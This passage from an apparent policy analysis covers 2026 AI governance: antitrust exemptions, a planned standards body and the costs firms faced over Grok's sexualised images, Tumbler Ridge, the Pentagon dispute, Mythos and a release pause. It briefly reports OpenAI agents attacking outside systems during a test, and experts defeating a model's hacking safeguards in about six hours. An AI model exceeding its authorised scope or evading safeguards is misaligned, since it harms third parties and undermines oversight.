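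The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th)*, and PolicyRisk listed no votes on it as of late August. The House version has sponsors from both parties. Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026) reports that senators tried in September to add an antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill. The question was apparently still unsettled on 17 November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether safety cooperation needed special protection.

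The bill's supporters focus particularly on copying. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office, presents the measure mainly as a defence against Chinese espionage. Another bipartisan bill would have a federal agency write guidance on copying, according to Johnson's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026). The Trump administration also promised in April to help firms coordinate against copying. But it later dismissed as "moat-digging" the firms' request for a broad exemption that would let them slow development together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Politicians evidently find it easier to let firms work together against a foreign competitor than to let them agree on limits at home.

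### Calls for common standards in 2026

In September 2026 Amodei proposed three steps to slow the growth of AI capabilities. First, each leading firm would give outside evaluators ongoing access, similar to an employee's, to check its practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for others. Second, firms in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of unchecked progress, with government support where the law made this difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

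Amodei's main reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that OpenAI's agents had attacked outside systems during a test, neither of which involves a criminal customer. Evaluators inside a firm could also check how it handles misuse alerts, which competitors can't see, but only if that were made part of their job.

OpenAI made a similar appeal that month. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the UN Security Council that the company would slow down, and called for national and international standards. Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that the three firms were already developing a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers.

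Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a body tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors. The firms hoped to launch it by early 2027 but had not set out its enforcement powers. FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, can fine brokers and expel them from the business because the law requires most brokers to join it and a government agency supervises it. An AI body without such backing could set similar rules, but a firm that disliked them could leave.

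Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had first wanted government oversight. That plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it, according to 李 in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, a Chinese account of a report in The Information. The White House then told the three firms to agree among themselves first. Nvidia already led another group, the Open Secure AI Alliance, which had more than 30 members according to Uko (2026) in *OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic absent from Nvidia-led Open Secure AI Alliance*. The three firms, which make the leading closed models, were not members, so the industry had two camps.

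On 29 September, firms from these camps (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page pact asks for "four layers of controls and auditing", with checks by people outside the firm and supervision by an independent board, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Trump called it "morally binding", which means no court will enforce it, and Amodei called it only "a start". An auditor could use the pact to examine a firm's misuse classifiers, but its general terms don't specify which customers a firm must refuse or how many attacks its safeguards must stop.

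In November, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed a French call for AI safety and promised mechanisms for shutting systems down. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the call could not be enforced. In December, several of the same firms accepted ten principles, drawn up in Britain, for responsible development. The leading firms readily sign joint statements, so another signature is weak evidence that they will accept a burdensome rule.

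### Restraint or a barrier to competitors

Critics see a commercial motive in these proposals. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse." FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of firms that request both more regulation and an exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) points out that American firms are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models threaten their sales.

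Leading AI firms have a plausible motive to support rules that burden their rivals more than themselves. A rule that costs every firm $20 million a year would take 0.1 percent of the revenue of a firm that earns $20 billion, but 20 percent of the revenue of one that earns $100 million. A rule could also require monitoring that an open-weight developer can't do. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reports that the leading firms can't earn back their enormous investments unless they keep customers from moving to open-weight models.

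The firms can reply that solving a collective-action problem takes a common rule, and a careful firm that loses business by acting alone would rationally ask for one. This partly answers Ferguson, since regulation and a lawful agreement are two ways to get such a rule. But a cartel would want both too, so we can infer little about the firms' motive from the request. A selfish motive also wouldn't make a rule bad. If a small supplier's model helped criminals do $200 million of damage a year, a $20 million safeguard that prevented most of it would be worthwhile even if a larger competitor had lobbied for it.

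A rule that applies to any model above a tested level of danger is easier to defend than one that targets open weights or small firms as such. On this point the planned standards body looks better than its critics suggest. Meta and most open-weight developers would reportedly be exempt from its first evaluations, so the founders would at first bear the burden themselves. But some people in the industry worry that open-weight developers will have no say in standards that may later apply to them.

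Another sign of the leading firms' motives would be whether they make compliance cheaper for others. A firm that wanted less misuse would gain by giving smaller suppliers its test data and classifiers, while a firm that wanted fewer competitors would prefer to keep them to itself. The Forum has said it will share some tools more widely. If its members shared them even with suppliers that undercut their prices, it would be harder to argue that they were acting out of self-interest.

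The most direct evidence would come from comparing the market before and after a rule took effect. Researchers could send every supplier the same harmful and harmless requests both times, and track prices and the number of small firms. Fewer successful attacks across the whole market would support the rule. If small firms closed and prices rose while misusers succeeded as often as before, the critics would have been right about the rule's effect, whatever its sponsors intended.

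## Episodes in which policing misuse, or failing to, had a visible price

Most of the common standards that AI firms discussed in 2026 had caused nobody any loss by the end of the year. But several firms suffered visible consequences for what they had done, or failed to do, about harmful uses of their own systems. In two well-known episodes, a firm had failed to stop or report a user. In three others, a firm had refused a customer or held back a product.

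### Grok's sexualised images

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes the chatbot Grok and owned the social network X. In late 2025 it built Grok's image editor into X. A stranger could then take a photograph from someone's post, ask Grok to undress the person in it, and have the result appear on the same site.

Requests rose sharply after 31 December, when Musk posted a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok's account on X published more than 4.4 million images over the next nine days, compared with about 312,000 in the nine days before. They had AI models sort 525,000 of the images, checked a selection by hand, and estimated that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million were sexualised pictures of women.

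The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated just over 3 million, based on a random sample of 20,000 images from about the same days. Its figure is higher partly because it also counted men and children. It included people in swimwear too, and neither estimate shows how many of the people were real and had not consented. The sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, which the centre scaled up to about 23,000. With so few images, chance alone could have moved that estimate by about a fifth either way.

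xAI first changed who could make the images. On 8 January X limited image creation to users who paid for premium features, which greatly reduced the number of pictures. On 14 January it restricted what they could make, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, and said that Grok's X account would no longer show real people in clothing such as bikinis. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The new limits didn't cover Grok's own app and website, where people could go on making sexual images in private.

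Ofcom, the British media regulator, disclosed further restrictions on Grok in October. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) also cites a Reuters report that Grok had continued to make sexualised images even when users said the people in them had not consented. The company says abusers deliberately broke its rules and worked hard to get round its safeguards. It told Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*, that it had promptly tightened its protections, which are designed to refuse any request for explicit images of real people.

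xAI had chosen looser rules than its rivals. From the start, it advertised Grok as willing to answer "spicy" questions that most other AI systems reject. Virginia later sued over the images, and its complaint argues that most major developers had designed their products not to make sexualised pictures, while xAI's written instructions told Grok to "assume good intent". According to OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026), the complaint also alleges that xAI removed standard safeguards to push a "lagging product" to tens of millions of new users. This would fit the finding that New York's new garages, which needed customers most, were also the most lenient. But a complaint gives only one side, and the rivals' safeguards had holes too. *Wired* had reported in December 2025 that people were also using Google's and OpenAI's chatbots to turn photographs of clothed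 women into bikini pictures.

The company also spent little on policing. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year, or about 30 to 40 million for each team member.

Users didn't visibly punish xAI in the short run. On 6 January X's head of product announced that four days of heavy traffic had brought the highest engagement in the company's history. He didn't mention the images, and the American capture of Venezuela's president on 3 January would have drawn people to X anyway. By February X's subscriptions were bringing in revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion, according to Sacra, an investment research firm. Without a comparable December figure, it is impossible to tell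 how much the paywall on images added. Virginia said in its complaint that the paywall didn't stop the abuse and "simply made that generation profitable".

Investors stayed as well. On 6 January, with the scandal in the news, xAI announced it had raised $20 billion from Nvidia, Qatar's sovereign wealth fund and others (Bloomberg, *Musk’s xAI Closed $20 Billion Funding With Nvidia Backing*, 2026). That was $5 billion more than its target (Bowden, *xAI Raises $20B Series E to Accelerate Product Innovation and Expand*, 2026). The deal had been in preparation for months, so most investors had probably decided before the images spread. In February Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, bought xAI in a deal that valued it at $250 billion, up from $230 billion in January. Musk ran both companies, so the higher price is weak evidence of what an independent buyer would have paid.

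Governments reacted faster than customers. In January Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily blocked Grok, and Ofcom opened an investigation. The European Commission opened its own on 26 January (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). But Ofcom was still deciding in mid-October whether X had broken the law, and the European inquiry was still open in early December. Vergnolle points out that EU law already required X to assess the risks of its service, yet none of X's three annual reports had assessed Grok. One report rated the spread of child abuse images as a low risk.

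The EU has since added a more direct rule, a ban on AI tools that make sexual images of children, or of anyone without their consent. It took effect on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Unlike the American Take It Down Act, the ban applies to the tools as well as to publication. Vergnolle doubts that new rules will help much if regulators don't enforce the existing ones.

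### Lawsuits over the images

Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, X and the companies formerly called xAI on 23 November. Both states rely on consumer protection law, which punishes companies for misleading their customers. The Attorney General of Virginia's *Attorneys General Jones and Rayfield File Suit Against SpaceX* accordingly refers to justice for the millions of Virginians with X accounts. Consumer protection law is an awkward fit for harm to bystanders, because the person in an altered photograph may never have used X. Oregon also argues that offering the tool without adequate safeguards was unlawful in itself. If a court agrees, a company could be liable even if it had made no promises.

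The maximum penalty for each wilful violation is $2,500 in Virginia and $25,000 in Oregon, according to *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026). Ten thousand violations in Oregon would cost at most $250 million, just over 1 percent of what xAI raised in January. Oregon wants the court to count each misleading statement, omission or unfair tactic as a violation, so the total may depend little on how many pictures Grok made. The states also want the companies to give up any profits from the violations, and an order to change the product could cost more than the fines.

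Victims have sued too. In a proposed class action, a girl alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make more than 7,000 abuse images from a photograph of her at age 11. SC Media's *Class-action lawsuit against X.ai’s Grok tool expands with new plaintiffs* (2026) reports that, according to the suit, he chose Grok because it was less restrictive. If so, this is direct evidence that a misuser compared suppliers and picked a lax one. The same suit accuses Stability AI of weakening its safeguards after users complained. If it did, those users encouraged leniency, as do the drivers who prefer a lenient garage.

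In September a federal judge in California refused to pause a class action by women over Grok's deepfakes or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. xAI has sued one of its own users for making sexualised images of adults and children, as Moon (2026) reports in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*. Suing users may deter a few of them and supports xAI's argument that the users are to blame, but it doesn't make the tool harder to misuse.

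### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people, six of them children, at a home and a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The attacker also died. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier, after its automated tools flagged conversations about gun violence and staff reviewed them.

About a dozen employees discussed the account in June 2025, and some wanted to warn the Canadian police, according to *The Wall Street Journal*. OpenAI decided against it because it judged that the conversations didn't show a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm, which was its standard for reporting a user. The company has also said that reporting people too readily can distress young users and their families and invade their privacy. The attacker later opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police released the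 attacker's name.

OpenAI's detection had therefore worked. The ban ended one account's access to ChatGPT but didn't alert anyone who could have checked on the person. Whether a report would have prevented the attack is uncertain. The police had already visited the home several times over the attacker's mental health, and had once taken guns away but later returned them.

The Canadian government summoned OpenAI to Ottawa within days of the newspaper report. By the end of February the company had promised to report users even if they named no target, time or weapon, to set up a direct contact with the Canadian police, and to look harder for banned users who return. It said it would have reported the account under the new rules. Sam Altman apologised to the town in a letter in April. OpenAI made its 200 or so referrals in the third quarter of 2026 after the rules changed, which may explain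 some of them.

The mother of a badly wounded girl sued OpenAI in British Columbia in March. In late April, families filed seven suits in federal court in San Francisco, alleging that OpenAI's leaders had overruled safety staff and put the company's commercial interests first. The allegations are unproven, and the families must still persuade a court that OpenAI had a legal duty to warn. Since 1976, California has required psychotherapists to protect people whom a patient seriously threatens. But an AI firm with hundreds of millions of users knows much less about most of them than a therapist knows about a patient.

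OpenAI also faced pressure in the United States, where Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation into the company in April over the chats of a man accused of a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The Canadian episode therefore wasn't OpenAI's only reason to change its practice, but it was probably the main one, since the company made its promises to Canada so soon after the news.

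There is little sign that investors or customers punished OpenAI for Tumbler Ridge. On 27 February it announced $110 billion in new investment, again after months of negotiation. Many people deleted ChatGPT at the end of that month, but mainly because of OpenAI's deal with the American military. Rivals faced the same choice about whom to report, and at least one of them, Anthropic, also reported a user, the Florida woman.

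Firms now face more pressure to report users than to hold back. A firm may have to pay families if it fails to report a killer, but it rarely pays when the police question a harmless teenager because of its report. Suppose that one flagged account in 1,000 belongs to a future attacker. A firm that reports every flagged account sends the police to 999 harmless people for each attacker. That might still be worthwhile if each visit is brief and some attacks are preventable, but the firm has no strong reason to consider the harm to those 999 people, because little of it falls on the firm.

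### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Unlike a fraudster or a violent teenager, the US Defense Department was a lawful buyer with the power to punish a supplier that refused it. Anthropic's dispute with the department therefore shows more about whether a firm will restrain a powerful customer than about how well it polices crime.

In July 2025 the US Defence Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Anthropic didn't allow the military to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, or for weapons that select and attack targets without human control. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told the department to buy AI on terms that permitted any lawful use. In late February he gave Anthropic until the 27th to accept them.

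The department said it had no plans for either of the forbidden uses, but that the law, not a supplier, should set its limits. One argument for this view is that voters can remove a government but not a company's managers. Amodei refused, arguing that current AI wasn't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that the law hadn't caught up with the surveillance AI makes possible.

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving some up to six months. Defense Secretary Hegseth said he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use for sabotage. The formal notice, in early March, barred contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

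Rivals quickly took Anthropic's place. xAI had already agreed to the department's terms for classified work, and OpenAI announced an agreement on the night of the 27th. OpenAI said it shared Anthropic's objections to mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, but its contract allowed all lawful uses and relied heavily on existing law to rule out both. After criticism from users and its own staff, Altman conceded the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". In early March OpenAI added explicit language against domestic surveillance of Americans. So Anthropic's refusal didn't keep AI from the military, but it may have led a rival to accept a stricter contract than it would otherwise have signed.

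Some consumers rewarded Anthropic. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store on 28 February. The analytics firm Sensor Tower found that Americans uninstalled the ChatGPT app about four times as often that day as the day before. These consumers did the opposite of the gun owners who boycotted Smith & Wesson. But Anthropic had advertised during the Super Bowl three weeks earlier, and demand for its coding tools was already growing fast. Free downloads bring in little money unless people keep using the app and pay for it.

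Business customers were more nervous, because many of them also sell to the government. Anthropic's executives told a court that the label had disrupted negotiations and could cost the company billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. Anthropic was suing, so it had reason to make its losses look large. Even so, the label threatened far more revenue than losing the contract did, since the contract's $200 million was little more than 1 percent of the $14 billion a year that Anthropic was earning in February.

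The courts protected Anthropic only in part. On 26 March a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, blocked the president's order and Hegseth's label while the case continued, calling them "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second label, which the department had issued under another law. For the time being, Anthropic could again sell to other agencies, but not for work on the department's contracts. In May the department announced agreements for classified work with several other companies, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon.

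The two limits may not fully explain why the sanction was so severe. Officials in the Trump administration had been quarrelling with Anthropic over AI regulation since at least the previous autumn, and another company might have lost only its contract for the same refusal. But other firms could see that if they refused a government, they might lose customers well beyond it.

### Mythos and restricted access

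In April 2026 Anthropic held back a model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of what criminals might do with it. Anthropic announced on 7 April that the model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including one in the operating system OpenBSD that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. The model could also write code to exploit many such flaws. Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access, including Microsoft, Google, Apple and JPMorgan Chase, so they could find and repair weaknesses before attackers had a similar tool.

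Restricting Mythos cost Anthropic sales, though it is hard to say how many. The partners received up to $100 million in free use, after which Anthropic charged them five times the price of its best public model. Some sceptics suspected that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve Mythos to everyone, in which case it lost fewer sales than it seemed to. The announcement also brought Anthropic enormous publicity as the maker of a model too dangerous to sell to the public.

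Bloomberg reported two weeks later that a small group of unauthorised people had bypassed the restriction and reached the model through one of Anthropic's outside vendors, apparently out of curiosity.

OpenAI responded within a week, on 14 April, by offering vetted defenders GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model with fewer limits on security work. It planned to admit thousands of individuals, a much wider group than Anthropic's. On 23 April it released GPT-5.5 to paying customers generally. The British AI Security Institute found it about as good at hacking as Mythos Preview. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, Mythos Preview completed every step in three of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two of ten.

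Anthropic's lead over a publicly available rival had lasted 16 days from the announcement, very little time to repair thousands of flaws. GPT-5.5 did have safeguards against malicious hacking, so an ordinary criminal couldn't simply use its full capabilities. But the institute's experts needed only about six hours to find a technique that defeated the safeguards. Restricting access at one firm can't give defenders much time when its closest competitor is only weeks behind and sells more freely.

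*The Wall Street Journal* reported in late April that White House officials opposed Anthropic's plan to let about 70 more organisations use Mythos. They worried about security and about whether the company had enough computing power to serve the government as well.

Anthropic later offered the public a successor with stronger safeguards, Claude Fable 5, and kept Mythos 5 for vetted users. In June the American government issued a suspension order. The episode shows that the government can intervene even after a firm has paid for safeguards and released its models carefully. The order did not end public access permanently, since Fable was on general sale later in the year.

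The government's role makes it hard to read this episode as a reward or a punishment for restraint. Officials take most interest in the most capable models, so a firm that leads in hacking ability will probably attract their attention however it behaves. The restriction, the suspension and the dispute with the Pentagon evidently didn't put investors off. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised a record $81 billion when it listed its shares in November.

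### The November pause

On 30 November, eleven days after the shares began trading, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had recently stopped the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. The company had delayed some launches because it found the classifiers "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require (quoted in Johnson 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). This is one of the clearest cases of a leading firm giving up sales specifically to prevent misuse, though Anthropic did not say how much the delay cost.

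Most of the headlines were about another decision in the same essay, Anthropic's plan to delay training its next model by at least six weeks, and longer if its progress by January was unsatisfactory. The delay was meant to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted it. Only the release pause directly concerned what customers might do with a model.

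*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares opened roughly 7 percent higher after the essay appeared. The rise is weak evidence that investors reward a firm for policing misuse, because they learned about the release pause and the training delay together. Rumours had also spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. Some experts thought the rumours overblown, but an investor who believed them would have had a reason to buy.

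The shares had also traded for only seven days, so nobody knew how much they normally moved. Barnett and King measured such effects on chemical companies by averaging over many accidents, which isn't possible with a single opening price. Even if the essay did cause a rise, safety might have had little to do with it, because delaying training frees more chips to serve paying customers.

Other groups had pressed Anthropic harder than investors had. More than 100 people protested outside its San Francisco headquarters on the day of its stock market debut, and days earlier a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Several prominent researchers had broken with the company in previous months. Nolan also reports that Anthropic was moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already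 moved. Such transfers are expensive, so a company that wanted only good publicity would be unlikely to make them.

Zvi Mowshowitz is more sceptical of Amodei's claim that Anthropic has often given up revenue for its mission. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a cost, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced to act in ways outsiders can't easily see. The release pause could be a case of doing the right thing at a cost or of being forced to act, because a firm whose classifiers weren't ready might have feared another suspension order or a lawsuit if it had gone ahead.

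Amodei hoped the example would put pressure on other firms, as his race-to-the-top argument implies it would. In early December it was still too soon to tell whether rivals would follow, or whether customers who wanted the newest models would switch to those rivals.

### Who imposed the price

| Episode | Buyers | Investors | Courts | Governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | Record traffic, no visible loss | Raised $20 billion | Suits by states and victims pending | Temporary bans, investigations and a new EU rule |
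| Tumbler Ridge | No clear loss | Raised $110 billion | Families' suits pending | Pressure to change the rules on police reports |
| Pentagon | Consumers gained, some businesses hesitant | No lasting harm visible | Partly blocked the sanction | Lost contract and blacklisting |
| Mythos | Sales given up by choice | No lasting harm visible | No known penalty | Objection to wider access and a suspension order |
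| November pause | Launches delayed by choice | Shares opened 7 percent higher | No known penalty | No known penalty |

Governments imposed the quickest and clearest penalties, but not only on careless firms. Anthropic faced a blacklisting for refusing to drop its usage limits, while xAI, whose tool had produced millions of sexualised images, faced temporary bans and slow inquiries. The Pentagon agreed to use xAI's model for classified work within two months of the scandal. An official penalty encourages firms to police misuse only if it depends on how well they protect the public, and the Pentagon's penalty against Anthropic did not depend on that.

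The courts' responses matched the harm better but came more slowly. Judge Lin acted within a month because Anthropic asked for an urgent order, but the people harmed through Grok and at Tumbler Ridge have to prove what the firms knew and what duty the firms owed them. A future judgment can still influence a firm today if its lawyers expect to lose.

Investors put money into xAI and OpenAI at the height of their scandals, and into Anthropic after it had turned down business. The simplest explanation is that they expected such large profits from AI that these episodes barely changed their estimates. Buyers reacted most strongly to the Pentagon dispute, which was in the news for days and involved a product with an obvious alternative they could download. They could not have rewarded OpenAI in the same way for reporting a dangerous user, because a successful report would probably never have become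 public.
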